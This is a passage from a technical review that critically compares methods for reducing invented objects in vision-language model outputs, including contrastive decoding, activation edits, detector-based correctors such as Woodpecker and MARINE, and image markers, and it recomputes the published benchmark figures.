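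The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 57.0 to 39.5 percent, and coverage rose slightly, from 75.0 to 76.3 percent. The baseline was sampling. The experiment didn't include greedy decoding, but it did include beam search, which keeps several candidate answers going and picks the most probable. With beam search, 50.7 percent of captions had an invented object. Bendre and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both put greedy decoding at about 50 percent for this model. The set-ups differ, but the gain over greedy decoding is probably still around ten points.

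The gains on other models may be no larger than those from greedy decoding alone. Qwen2-VL improved by 6.3 points, from 33.2 to 26.9 percent, while Bendre and colleagues gained 8.4 points on the later Qwen2.5-VL just by switching from sampling to greedy decoding. On POPE, LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 81.7 to 83.9 percent, still below the 85.5 percent they measured for plain greedy decoding.

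Anand and colleagues also ran a control much like the one that the noisy-image method failed. Using only the run without the picture, they removed text either according to attention or at random. Choosing by attention gave 43.2 percent and choosing at random gave 50.7 percent, so what the method subtracts matters here. However, the full method took about three times as long as sampling.

*Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) improves the picture that the noisy-image method subtracts. It uses DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, to find the most prominent regions, and covers 80 percent of the picture with its average colour. On POPE's random questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.7 percent with "regular decoding", 87.6 with ordinary noise and 89.5 with this method.

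Chen and colleagues don't say whether regular decoding means sampling or greedy, but it is probably sampling. Yin and colleagues report that the same model's accuracy, averaged over POPE's three image collections, is 84.0 percent with sampling and 88.4 percent with greedy decoding. The "regular" score is within a point of the sampling figure at all three difficulty levels. Measured against the greedy figures, the improvement shrinks from almost five points to about one. This comparison is approximate because Chen and colleagues used the corrected answer key for the COCO questions. They report no CHAIR scores, so their results provide little evidence about captions.

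In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtract a word's log-probability without any visual information from its log-probability with the picture, then penalise words with a low difference. They also measured this difference in LLaVA's captions, where the average fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second, which supports Anand and colleagues' diagnosis.

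The difference was a weak detector of invented objects, though, with an AUROC of only 0.588 on 50 images. The researchers say that this beats the model's confidence (0.401) and the spread of its probabilities (0.380). But a detector that scores below 0.5 can be made useful by reversing its scores, which would give those two AUROCs of about 0.60 and 0.62, both higher than 0.588.

Their benchmark results are mixed. The method did well against sampling and beam search on POPE's random questions, but the comparison had no greedy baseline. On 96 open questions graded by a GPT model, it scored 3.55, compared with 1.69 for the next best method. An older decoding method did better on CHAIR, where 50.5 percent of its captions contained an invented object, compared with 53.0 percent for the new method. Zhao and colleagues also mention SIRA, a 2026 method by Qin and colleagues that creates the degraded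 run inside the model by masking attention.

### Editing the model's activations

Other methods change the vectors inside the model while it runs, often called its activations, and leave the final scores alone. In each layer of a language model, attention is followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. Guo and colleagues suspected that the feed-forward networks supply the language prior, so they weakened one of them:

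$$h^{(l+1)}=\tilde h^{(l)}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}(\tilde h^{(l)})$$

Here $\tilde h^{(l)}$ is the token's vector after attention in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the feed-forward output that the method removes.

The suspicion rests on 50 POPE questions, of which LLaVA answered 10 wrongly. Attention pushed towards the right answer whether LLaVA was right or wrong. The feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the right answer when the model was right (+8.4) and towards the wrong one when it was wrong (−3.5). This evidence is limited, because ten errors is a small sample and some part of the model has to push towards a wrong answer whenever it gives one. Weakening these networks also risks harming correct answers, since their push was stronger when the model was right.

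The comparison is fairer than most because every method in it used greedy decoding. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 COCO images, including those for two other methods that edit activations. One increases the model's attention to the image, and the other adds a "steering vector" that moves the model's activations in a direction linked to visual information.

| | Captions with an invented object | Real objects covered | Caption length |
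|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.8% | 80.6% | 101.2 |
| Noisy image | 58.6% | 82.1% | 105.5 |
| Weakened feed-forward network | 46.6% | 78.7% | 98.6 |
| More attention to the picture | 35.6% | 74.8% | 107.6 |
| Steering vector | 19.2% | 62.6% | 86.2 |

With the feed-forward network weakened, 16 fewer of the 500 captions contained hallucinations, but coverage fell by two points. Some of that improvement may be luck, because Guo and colleagues tried twelve layers on the same test and reported the best one, layer 20. Removing the feed-forward output in layer 16, 17, 18 or 19 made hallucination worse, even though all four are within the range they had blamed for it. Results on other models were mixed. InstructBLIP's hallucination rate fell from 63.4 to 49.2 percent with little loss of coverage, Qwen2.5-VL's stayed at 36.6, and InternVL3's rose from 29.2 to 31.0. The method adds little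 time. An answer took 122 milliseconds instead of 118, while the noisy-image method needed 285.

Increasing attention to the picture had a much larger effect on LLaVA. The captions didn't get shorter, but they lost almost six points of coverage, so part of the gain came from mentioning fewer real objects. The method also transferred badly to other models. It lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE's random COCO questions from 87.2 to 69.0 percent and made Qwen2.5-VL's captions slightly worse. The steering vector removed most of the faulty captions but also cut coverage by more than a fifth, a loss few users would accept.

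All of these edits apply to every picture in the same way. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, instead remove particular objects. They pass the visual tokens' vectors through the language model's output layer, at every layer, and record the highest probability that any of them gives to a word such as "bench". This number tends to be higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. To erase a suspect object, they take a vector $t$ that represents its name and subtract it from each visual token's vector $k$ that points in a similar direction:

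$$k' = k-\alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t\qquad\text{if } k\cdot t>0$$

With $\alpha=1$, this removes exactly the part of $k$ that points along $t$. For LLaVA, $\alpha$ is 3.5, which pushes that part well below zero, so the vector points away from "bench".

Editing out one object at a time removed 86.0 percent of LLaVA's invented objects from its captions, but only 6.9 percent of the real objects it had mentioned. So an edit aimed at a real object by mistake would usually do no harm.

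When Jiang and colleagues erased all the invented objects in each picture at once, LLaVA's share of faulty captions fell from 51.1 to 35.5 percent and InstructBLIP's from 54.1 to 33.2, while the number of real objects mentioned barely changed. That experiment used the correct labels to decide what to erase, which nobody has in practice. Using the model's own probabilities instead, they report a reduction in hallucination of up to 25.7 percent compared with the unedited model. LLaVA's unedited rate is close to what other teams report with greedy decoding, so an unusually weak baseline probably doesn't explain the improvement.

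### From one failed method to all of them

Yin et al. and Bendre et al. tested three versions of one idea. They showed that these versions barely distinguish invented objects from real ones, and that much of their reported success came from easier comparisons. The experiments don't show that every method applied after training must fail, though some critics would conclude this on the grounds that the fault is in the weights. Subtracting a noisy run fails because the correction is poorly targeted, and the targeting could be improved without changing the weights.

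There are already signs that what matters is how accurately a method targets invented objects. Jiang and colleagues' edits affected invented objects far more often than real ones. Zheng and colleagues' caption-rewriting method also targets suspect objects, and it barely reduced LLaVA's coverage.

The layer-8 finding also counts against the critics' broader conclusion. If the model's activations show whether an object is present, a correction can use them without any change to the weights. Bendre and colleagues built an artificial correction of this kind, though only to calibrate their test. It lowered the score of "yes" according to a probe's reading of the activations, and it separated invented objects from real ones far better than any of the three published methods. However, the probe needed labelled examples for training, and the correction applies only to yes-or-no questions. They also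 didn't report how it would affect the model's accuracy.

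## Using outside vision tools to inform or correct the answer

The corrections in the last section relied on the model's own scores and activations. An object detector can provide an outside check. This smaller network takes the original pixels, draws a box around each object it recognises, and gives each box a name and a score. It doesn't use the model's visual tokens, so it may pick up details that those tokens have lost. Developers can use a detector to check a finished answer, add its findings to the prompt, or use them to guide the model's choice of each word.

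### What a checker gains and loses

Suppose a caption names ten objects, eight of which are really in the image. A program checks each one with an object detector and deletes those the detector doesn't confirm. If the detector confirms 90 percent of the real objects and 10 percent of the invented ones, the caption keeps 7.2 real objects and 0.2 invented ones on average. Precision rises from 80 percent to 7.2/7.4, or about 97 percent, but the caption loses a tenth of the real objects it named.

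Now suppose the detector shares many of the model's mistakes, such as labeling a low wall as a bench, and confirms half of the invented objects. The caption then keeps 7.2 real objects and 1 invented one. Precision reaches only about 88 percent, and the caption loses as much true content as before.

In general, if the detector confirms a share $t$ of the real objects and a share $f$ of the invented ones, then

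$$\left(\frac{\text{real}}{\text{invented}}\right)_{\text{after}}=\left(\frac{\text{real}}{\text{invented}}\right)_{\text{before}}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The caption starts with 4 real objects for each invented one. The first detector multiplies that ratio by 9 and the second by only 1.8. The relevant $f$ is the one for the objects this particular model invents. Those objects are usually plausible in the scene, so a detector's score on an ordinary test can be too optimistic.

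A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the program keeps only the objects that both detectors confirm, the share of real objects kept, $t$, falls to 0.81, and the share of hallucinated objects kept, $f$, falls to 0.01. Precision then exceeds 99 percent, but the caption loses almost a fifth of its real objects.

### Woodpecker: checking a finished answer

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is an early corrector of this kind, with five steps. Suppose a model describes the street photograph as "A woman sits on a bench with a dog".

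1. GPT-3.5, a text-only language model, extracts the main objects: woman, bench, dog.
2. GPT-3.5 writes questions about them, such as how many benches there are and what the woman is doing.
3. A detector, Grounding DINO, answers the questions about existence and number. BLIP-2, a model that gives short answers about images, handles the rest.
4. The program turns the answers into statements, such as "There is no bench".
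5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the caption to agree with the statements and adds the coordinates of each object's box.

The team tested Woodpecker on a small version of POPE, with 50 images and 300 questions at each difficulty level. The error counts in the table, calculated from the published percentages, are out of 150 present and 150 absent objects at each level.

| | Accuracy | Present objects denied | Absent objects confirmed |
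|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, random | 86.0% → 87.7% | 24 → 32 | 18 → 5 |
| LLaVA, adversarial | 73.3% → 80.7% | 23 → 34 | 57 → 24 |
| MiniGPT-4, random | 54.7% → 85.3% | 98 → 34 | 38 → 10 |
| mPLUG-Owl, random | 62.0% → 86.3% | 8 → 33 | 106 → 8 |
| mPLUG-Owl, adversarial | 56.3% → 81.0% | 5 → 31 | 126 → 26 |

The Woodpecker paper highlights gains of 24 points for mPLUG-Owl and 31 for MiniGPT-4. But these two models and LLaVA started with very different scores on the random questions and ended with nearly the same ones. For yes-or-no questions, Woodpecker mostly replaces the model's answer with the detector's, so weaker models gain more. LLaVA, the best of the three, gained five correct answers out of 300.

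In the adversarial rows, LLaVA's corrected answers still confirmed 24 of the 150 absent objects that usually appear in such scenes, compared with 5 of the 150 random ones. The tools make more false confirmations for the same plausible objects that the model wrongly reports, which is why the detector's independence from the model matters.

### Visual Evidence Prompting: telling the model what the detector found

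A corrector that works on the finished text can't use the model's own view of the picture. In *Visual Evidence Prompting Mitigates Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead give the model the output of vision tools before it answers. An object detector, DETR, lists and counts the objects. For questions about relations, a second network, RelTR, lists pairs such as "dog near bicycle". A program turns the list into a sentence and places it before the user's question, and the model answers from both the picture and the list. The method needs no access to the model's scores or weights, so it also works with closed models.

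The table shows results without and with the list. The relation test has 2,400 questions, such as whether a man is sitting on a bed.

| | POPE, adversarial: accuracy | Descriptions: invented share of objects | Relations: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.2% → 87.4% | 8.1% → 6.8% | 61.9% → 68.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 84.9% → 89.4% | 8.6% → 7.7% | 70.2% → 70.5% |
| GPT-4V | 82.2% → 86.4% | 7.0% → 6.8% | 75.6% → 76.1% |
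| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.4% → 87.3% | 8.7% → 7.6% | 69.1% → 71.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.4% → 87.5% | 5.3% → 5.0% | 69.6% → 70.6% |

The list helped every model on every test, but much more on POPE's questions than on descriptions. POPE suits this method unusually well because its questions cover the same 80 kinds of object that DETR learned to detect. The list also helped with objects from collections other than COCO, raising LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 66.2 to 73.5 percent. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model has less to gain. Qwen-VL-Max scored 87.9 percent on the same POPE questions without a list, slightly more than LLaVA-1.5 with one.

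Better detectors helped more, but with diminishing returns. LLaVA-1.5 reached 84.1 percent with the weakest of six detectors, which scored 28.7 out of 100 on a standard detection test. It reached 87.4 percent with DETR, which scored 43.5, and 88.0 percent with the best detector, which scored 58.0. Li, Huang and colleagues also found that false entries in the list did more harm than missing ones, which makes sense because the model can still see an object that the list leaves out.

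To test whether the models just copy the list, the researchers kept the list but replaced the picture with a random one. Accuracy fell from 87.4 to 80.4 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 89.4 to 69.3 percent for LLaVA-1.6, so both models also use the picture. However, LLaVA-1.5 did as well with the right list and the wrong picture as it had with the right picture and no list.

The list also changes the model's internal processing, though not its weights, so it does more than edit the finished text. When asked about a backpack, LLaVA-1.5 attended to a shoulder bag and answered "yes". With the list, it attended less to the bag and answered "no". In 200 wrong answers that the team examined, the list made missed objects more prominent in the model's activations and invented ones less prominent.

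### MARINE: steering each word

A model may ignore the list or follow it too closely. MARINE, by Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Image-Grounded Guidance*, makes the strength of its influence adjustable. It uses DETR and RAM++, a network that labels images without drawing boxes, and lists only the objects that both report. The model then runs twice for each word, with the list ($c$) and without it:

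$$\log \hat p(y_t)=\gamma\,\log p(y_t\mid v,c,x,y_{<t})+(1-\gamma)\,\log p(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})$$

up to normalisation. With $\gamma=0$ the list has no effect, and with $\gamma=1$ the model answers as if the list were simply part of the prompt. The team recommends values between 0.3 and 0.7.

Suppose the model gives "bench" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.3 without the list, but 0.05 and 0.6 with it. With $\gamma=0.5$, the new scores are $\sqrt{0.5\times0.05}\approx0.16$ for "bench" and $\sqrt{0.3\times0.6}\approx0.42$ for "dog". Like contrastive decoding, MARINE needs two runs, but it adds a run with more information instead of subtracting one with less.

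In an earlier manuscript of the paper, Zhao, Deng and colleagues compare MARINE with Woodpecker on captions of COCO images. The captions were short, so hallucination was much rarer than in the long descriptions in earlier sections. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an invented object and, in the last column, the average share of an image's real objects that the caption mentions.

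| | LLaVA | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-v2 | mPLUG-Owl2 | InstructBLIP | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.6 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 40.3 |
| Woodpecker | 19.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 38.0 |
| MARINE | 17.8 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 44.5 |

MARINE reduced hallucination in four of the five models and increased coverage, which few methods in the previous section did. The exception, MiniGPT-v2, mentioned more real objects but also more invented ones. MARINE took about twice as long per word as greedy decoding, and Woodpecker took about 3.6 times as long.

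LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 79.4 to 85.0 percent. The published share of "yes" answers shows that the model confirmed 11 percent of absent objects, down from 32 percent, but also only 81 percent of present ones, down from 91 percent.

Two further experiments show the limits of this approach. In the first, the team replaced the detectors' findings with a perfect list of objects, but the models didn't always use it. LLaVA-1.5 reached 92.0 percent but still confirmed about 15 percent of the absent objects. The original LLaVA reached only 75.6 percent and confirmed almost half of them.

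The second experiment varied the tools and showed that a detector's mistakes can end up in the answer. With DETR alone, 10.5 percent of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object, compared with 8.8 percent with no tool. For the original LLaVA, listing everything that either tool reported raised the rate from 26.6 to 30.4 percent, while listing only what both reported lowered it to 17.8 percent. LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better with the longer list, though, so requiring agreement isn't always best.

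### The newest checkers

Woodpecker lets a language model rewrite the whole answer. Three checkers from 2026 limit how much of the text can change.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, delete only the objects that a detector doesn't support. Their program finds the object names in a caption and looks up each one in four phrasings, such as "bench" and "a photo of bench". The detector, OWL-ViT, accepts any phrase and returns boxes with scores. If there really is a bench, all four phrasings should score well and lead to the same place in the picture. The program therefore computes

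$$S=\sqrt{S_{\text{sem}}\,S_{\text{spa}}}$$

where $S_{\text{sem}}$ is the average of the best scores and $S_{\text{spa}}$ measures how far the boxes agree and how clearly the best box beats the runner-up. If either is low, so is $S$. Below a threshold, the program deletes the phrase, or substitutes a neutral one if a deletion would break the sentence, and leaves everything else as it was.

The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 49.4 to 32.8 percent. Deleting the same number of objects at random lowered it to 43.4 percent, so about a third of the improvement comes from deletion itself and the rest from choosing which objects to delete. Most of the benefit of choosing requires only the four phrasings, since averaging their scores and ignoring the boxes' positions gave 33.0 percent. The check added 16 percent to the running time.

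The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 13.8 to 8.2 percent. The formula above gives a $t/f$ of about 1.8 for this drop, the same as for the detector that shares the model's mistakes. The method rejected 464 of the 1,569 objects it checked. Of those 1,569, 1,158 were definitely in the pictures, so at most 411 were invented and the method deleted at least 53 real objects.

*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) shortens captions without rewriting them or using an outside tool. Its method, "claim admission", compares the probability the model assigns to each sentence when given the real picture and when given a blank one. For LLaVA-1.5, a sentence passes if the picture makes its words at least 28 percent more probable on average. The method always keeps the first sentence and cuts the caption off at the first later one that fails, so it also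 removes any correct sentences after that point.

Cutting the captions short halved the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object, from 21.9 to 10.9 percent. But shortening them would help even without a good test, because 4.1 percent of the objects in first sentences were invented, compared with 17.9 percent from the fourth sentence on. Han and colleagues report that the captions matched human ones slightly better after the cut, but COCO's human captions are single sentences, so that comparison barely measures the loss of later details.

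On POPE, the same method adjusts the scores of "yes" and "no". LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 87.2 to 90.4 percent on the random questions but fell from 83.5 to 81.0 on the adversarial ones. The published accuracy and F1 imply that the model wrongly answered "yes" for about 365 of the 1,500 absent objects in the adversarial questions, up from about 145. Ren and colleagues' detector-based method had the opposite effect on the same model. Averaged over three image collections, the model's accuracy fell from 90.3 to 88.5 percent on random questions and rose from 79.9 to 83.1 on adversarial ones. An outside tool seems to help most with plausible objects, where the model's own signals are least reliable, although the two tests differ in their images and settings.

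The third checker, *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda et al., CVPR 2026), covers more than objects. It uses two copies of a large Qwen2.5-VL model, trained to correct captions written by other models. The first marks wrong words and sorts them into six types: object, attribute, number, written text, relation and named fact. The second reviews each mark and proposes a replacement. An ordinary program copies the rest of the caption, so the unmarked words can't change.

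Wider coverage matters because only 30 percent of the errors in GPT-4o's captions concerned objects, while 35 percent concerned attributes. But ZINA still misses many errors, with an F1 of 45.2 for finding and classifying them, compared with 29.4 for GPT-4o. Both models also received a detailed human-written description of the picture, which a new photograph would not have. GPT-4o still scored 27.0 without the picture, so most of its score came from comparing two texts. ZINA is therefore more useful for analysing errors and producing training data than for correcting answers as people use a model.

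### Does correction only overwrite the answer?

Zhao, Deng and colleagues, who developed MARINE, argue that correctors like Woodpecker leave the root cause of hallucination in place, "just overwrite the generated response" and may introduce new hallucinations.

Woodpecker can introduce new errors when it corrects an answer. The first version of *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Classifier-Free Guidance* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with a photograph of dolls in a bedroom. LLaVA wrongly confirmed that there was a book in the photograph. Woodpecker removed the mention of the book, but its new answer mentioned two beds where there was one and included rows of coordinates that the user hadn't asked for.

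The caption results hint at the same problem. Woodpecker raised the share of InstructBLIP's captions with an invented object from 5 to 8 percent. Deleting objects can't raise that share, so if both figures cover the same images, the rewriting must have added invented objects. The evidence is weak, because all of Woodpecker's scores are multiples of half a percent, which suggests a test on only 200 images, so the increase would be about six captions.

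A better measure is how many errors a method fixes for each one it adds. Ren and colleagues counted both on POPE's adversarial GQA questions. At a moderate strength, their method corrected 240 of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers and made 109 correct ones wrong. This is a net improvement, but adding almost one error for every two fixed is a serious drawback if, for example, missing an obstacle is worse than inventing one. At higher strengths, the method made more correct answers wrong and the net gain shrank.

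The criticism that correction methods overwrite the model's answer applies to Woodpecker, which passes the whole answer to another model. It hardly applies to a program that deletes one phrase, and it does not apply to Visual Evidence Prompting, where the model writes its own answer with more information.

The remaining criticism, that the cause of hallucination is still there, also applies to MARINE. The MARINE paper attributes hallucination partly to an encoder that provides too little visual detail, and it describes the method as targeting that cause. But MARINE leaves the encoder unchanged and uses outside vision tools to make up for the missing detail.

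The best reply is that users need the missing information, wherever it comes from. A detector may still supply a detail that the visual tokens have lost, while further training of the language model alone could not.

The gains reported here don't prove that this is what happens. A detector's list would also help if the visual tokens contained the object but the model failed to use it, which earlier experiments found is common. To separate the two cases, researchers would have to look for the corrected objects in the visual tokens. The reply also depends on the tool being independent of the model's encoder, and tools vary in how independent they are. OWL-ViT is built on a CLIP-style model, and LLaVA's encoder is also CLIP-style, so OWL-ViT may miss some of the same details.

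## Drawing markers on the image

Markers such as boxes, numbers and grid lines reach the model through the image, whereas the tools in the last section passed their findings as text or through the model's word scores. Markers need no access to weights or scores, so they work with closed models. Results vary more than for any other kind of post-processing, from large gains to near-total collapse in performance.

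### Red circles and numbered tags

*What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) reports an early success. To match a caption to a region of a photograph, CLIP chooses between copies of the photograph, each with a different candidate region circled. A plain red circle steered CLIP towards the region inside it better than boxes, arrows and other marks did. The paper links this to CLIP's training data and large capacity, and warns that the circle can also trigger unwanted biases.

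A circle can point to one object, but a model describing a whole scene must refer to many. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, used a segmentation network to divide each image into regions, then numbered every region. A number can easily land on the wrong object, so their program starts with the smallest region and places each number as far as possible from its region's edges, outside any smaller regions.

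They then asked GPT-4V, an early multimodal version of GPT-4, to find objects from phrases such as "the laptop behind the beer bottle". It was right 25.7 percent of the time when it had to write coordinates and 86.4 percent when it could answer with a tag's number. The test was small, with 177 objects in 100 images. The tags also made the task easier, because the segmentation network had already found the candidates and GPT-4V only had to pick one. It still made mistakes when tags were close together. In one picture, it gave the backpack's number for the person wearing it, because the backpack's tag was on the person's upper body.

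Yang and colleagues didn't measure hallucination. They tried some examples on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, which could hardly interpret the tags. They guess that GPT-4V did better because it was much larger and had trained on many figures and charts with labelled parts.

### Choosing a marker for each image

Woo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination*, tested whether markers reduce invented objects. Their system has three parts:

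- an object finder, SAM 2, which locates the objects in an image;
- a pool of markers, including boxes, circles, arrows, a dot at each object's centre, cropping, and a "reverse blur" that keeps the objects sharp;
- a router, a small network on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, which chooses one marker for each image or leaves the image alone.

SAM 2 outlines objects but doesn't label them. It can show the model that something is at a certain place but, unlike the detectors in the last section, not whether that thing is a bench.

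To train the router, the researchers tried every marker on photographs from COCO's training set and asked the model six POPE-style questions about each photograph. The marker that led to the most correct answers became the router's target, and they dropped photographs where markers tied for first. Each model needed its own router because different markers suited different models.

The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object. The third row uses whichever single marker did best for that model.

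| | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.8 | 53.6 | 44.9 | 38.5 |
| Random marker for each image | 61.7 | 53.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Same marker for every image | 56.3 | 48.5 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Router's choice | 46.3 | 41.5 | 32.0 | 31.7 |
| Best choice with the answers known | 27.7 | 18.5 | 8.4 | 7.4 |

Random markers made almost no difference, so drawing on the image doesn't help by itself. The router beat the best single marker for all four models, which is evidence that something about an image predicts which marker will help.

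All of these captions come from greedy decoding, so a weak sampling baseline can't explain the gains. But Woo and colleagues don't report how long the captions were or how many real objects they named. Their starting rates are also high. GPT-4o's rate without markers was 44.9 percent in their tests and 29.2 percent in those of Hasani and colleagues, who also used greedy decoding and COCO photographs. That gap is larger than the improvement in either study. Differences in the prompt, length limit or choice of images could explain it.

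GPT-4o's ratings of LLaVA's descriptions give some indirect evidence about detail. With the router, the total across five criteria rose from 35.2 to 36.4 out of 50, including small gains for detail and completeness. With the best single marker, the total fell to 33.0, and the score for avoiding false information fell from 7.5 to 6.9, even though CHAIR had improved. One of the two measurements must be misleading in that case. CHAIR could have missed new errors outside its 80 kinds of object, or GPT-4o could have misjudged the descriptions.

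The gains on POPE were much smaller. LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial questions rose from 79.7 to 81.3 percent. The published precision and recall imply that it confirmed about 29 percent of absent objects, down from 31, and missed slightly fewer real ones, so the improvement is modest but real. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.5 to 86.0 percent, even though it confirmed about 6.7 percent of absent objects, up from 5.5. It had tended to answer no, and its accuracy rose because it now recognised more of the real objects.

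Oddly, the router was trained on yes-or-no questions but improved captions much more than yes-or-no answers. This could be partly because the captions became shorter or vaguer, and nobody can rule that out without coverage figures.

### What choosing with hindsight measures

In the last row of the table, GPT-4o's rate falls much further, to 8.4 percent. Woo and colleagues got this figure by producing a caption with each marker, checking every caption against the correct labels and keeping the best. They describe the result as an upper bound and treat the gap between it and the router as room for improvement, but most of that improvement may not be possible.

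Suppose that no marker suits any image better than another, but each changes the image enough to produce a different caption with its own errors. If a share $p$ of captions contain an invented object and the errors are independent, the chance that all of $K$ captions contain one is

$$p^K$$

With three captions, the result is 24 percent for LLaVA, where $p$ is about 0.62, and 9 percent for GPT-4o, where $p$ is about 0.45. Someone who knew the answers and kept the cleanest of three captions would therefore report rates close to those in the last row, even though a router would have nothing to learn.

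This is only an illustration, because real captions of the same photograph share many errors and the pool has more than three markers. Greedy decoding doesn't remove the problem either, because a slight change to the image can still change the choice between two almost equally likely words. A useful control would repeat the selection with meaningless changes, such as slightly different image compression. If choosing in hindsight among those captions produced a similar drop, the last row would be little evidence about the effect of markers.

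The router's own result doesn't have this flaw, because the router chooses without seeing the answers. The result also partly carried over to new images. A router trained on COCO raised LLaVA's accuracy on adversarial GQA questions from 69.1 to 70.3 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for a router trained on GQA. The extra networks raised the time per token from 44 to 66 milliseconds, while contrastive decoding with a noisy image took 111 milliseconds.

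### A hidden label on each object

Hasani and colleagues use simpler marks that don't require an object detector. They divide an image into rows with horizontal lines, put a symbol such as @ or & at the start of each row, and use the same symbols in the prompt. To find out why this helps, they examined how Qwen2.5-VL processes the symbols internally.

The researchers made pictures with four rows, each containing a symbol and one coloured shape. For example, one picture might have a green square beside @ and a blue star beside &. They ran the model on this picture and copied the two shapes' vectors into a run on a second picture, but swapped their rows, so that the green square's vectors were beside & and the blue star's were beside @. They did not change the symbols' vectors.

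They then asked what was in row @ of the second picture. A model that went by position would answer "blue star". Qwen2.5-VL answered "green square", the shape beside @ in the picture @ came from. Over all the pairs they tested, the answers followed the original symbol 98 percent of the time and the current position 2 percent. Before the swap, the model had been right about every row.

So the vectors of each shape must contain a trace of the symbol next to it, and the model uses that trace to find the shape when a question mentions the symbol. Hasani and colleagues call these traces Grounding IDs. The traces work even when the symbol is nowhere in the second picture. In one test, that picture used different symbols, such as a plus and a percent sign, and the question was about @ or one of the other original symbols. In cases where the model had correctly answered "none" before the swap, it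 named the transferred shape 86 percent of the time afterward.

The effect also appears in InternVL3.5, where answers followed the transferred symbol 75 percent of the time for shape and 82 percent for colour. Guessing would give 25 and 12.5 percent.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and accuracy, because changing the vectors changed the answers. But it comes from drawings with four shapes, and the mechanism may matter less in a photograph of a street.

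### Crowded drawings

In the next test, Qwen2.5-VL had to list every shape in a drawing of 10, 15 or 20 shapes. The researchers also tested each half of the method separately by changing only the prompt or only the image.

| | F1, 10 objects | F1, 15 objects | F1, 20 objects | Precision, 20 objects | Recall, 20 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Prompt only | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
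| Image only | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

With 20 objects, the combination raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.62, which neither half achieved alone. With 10 objects, marking only the image slightly lowered F1, from 0.58 to 0.56, and a stricter accuracy score, from 0.42 to 0.38. Lines and symbols that the prompt doesn't explain may just be clutter when a scene is easy to describe without them.

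Without cues, the model evidently listed far more shapes than the drawing contained. For 20 objects, a recall of 0.45 means it got about 9 shapes right, and a precision of 0.14 means it listed roughly 64 in total. In a published example, it repeats "blue circle" five times, while the answer with rows and symbols lists it once. With both cues, the model listed about 18 shapes, of which 12 were right.

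Part of the gain therefore comes from stopping lists that run on too long. The prompt with symbols also states that there are four rows, includes an instruction to scan them in order, and provides an answer line for each one. These additions would help a model keep track of where it is in the image even if Grounding IDs didn't exist, and the "prompt only" result suggests that they account for a good part of the improvement.

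The F1 score depended heavily on the layout of the markers. Drawing a box around each of the 20 shapes gave an F1 of 0.44, and a numbered four-by-four grid gave 0.36. Putting a symbol on every shape, which is close to what Set-of-Mark does, gave 0.29.

### Labelled grids on photographs

For COCO photographs, horizontal lines weren't enough, so Hasani and colleagues switched to a grid, which had done rather poorly on drawings. The table shows their CHAIR results on 500 photographs with and without the cues. The results for the last two models come from an appendix.

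| | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% → 41.0% | 13.2% → 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 32.4% → 27.2% | 8.0% → 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% → 23.2% | 6.4% → 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.2% → 37.4% | 8.6% → 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 32.4% → 24.4% | 8.8% → 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 32.4% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 8.1% |

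The share of faulty captions fell for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote 34 fewer faulty captions out of 500. The open models used greedy decoding with a limit of 512 tokens. LLaVA's starting rate is close to what other teams report for greedy decoding, so the baseline looks fair.

The InternVL3.5 result is a reason for caution, because a larger share of the objects it mentioned were not in the image. Either its captions named fewer objects overall, or the captions that still had errors contained more of them. The paper reports neither caption length nor coverage, which would show which explanation is right.

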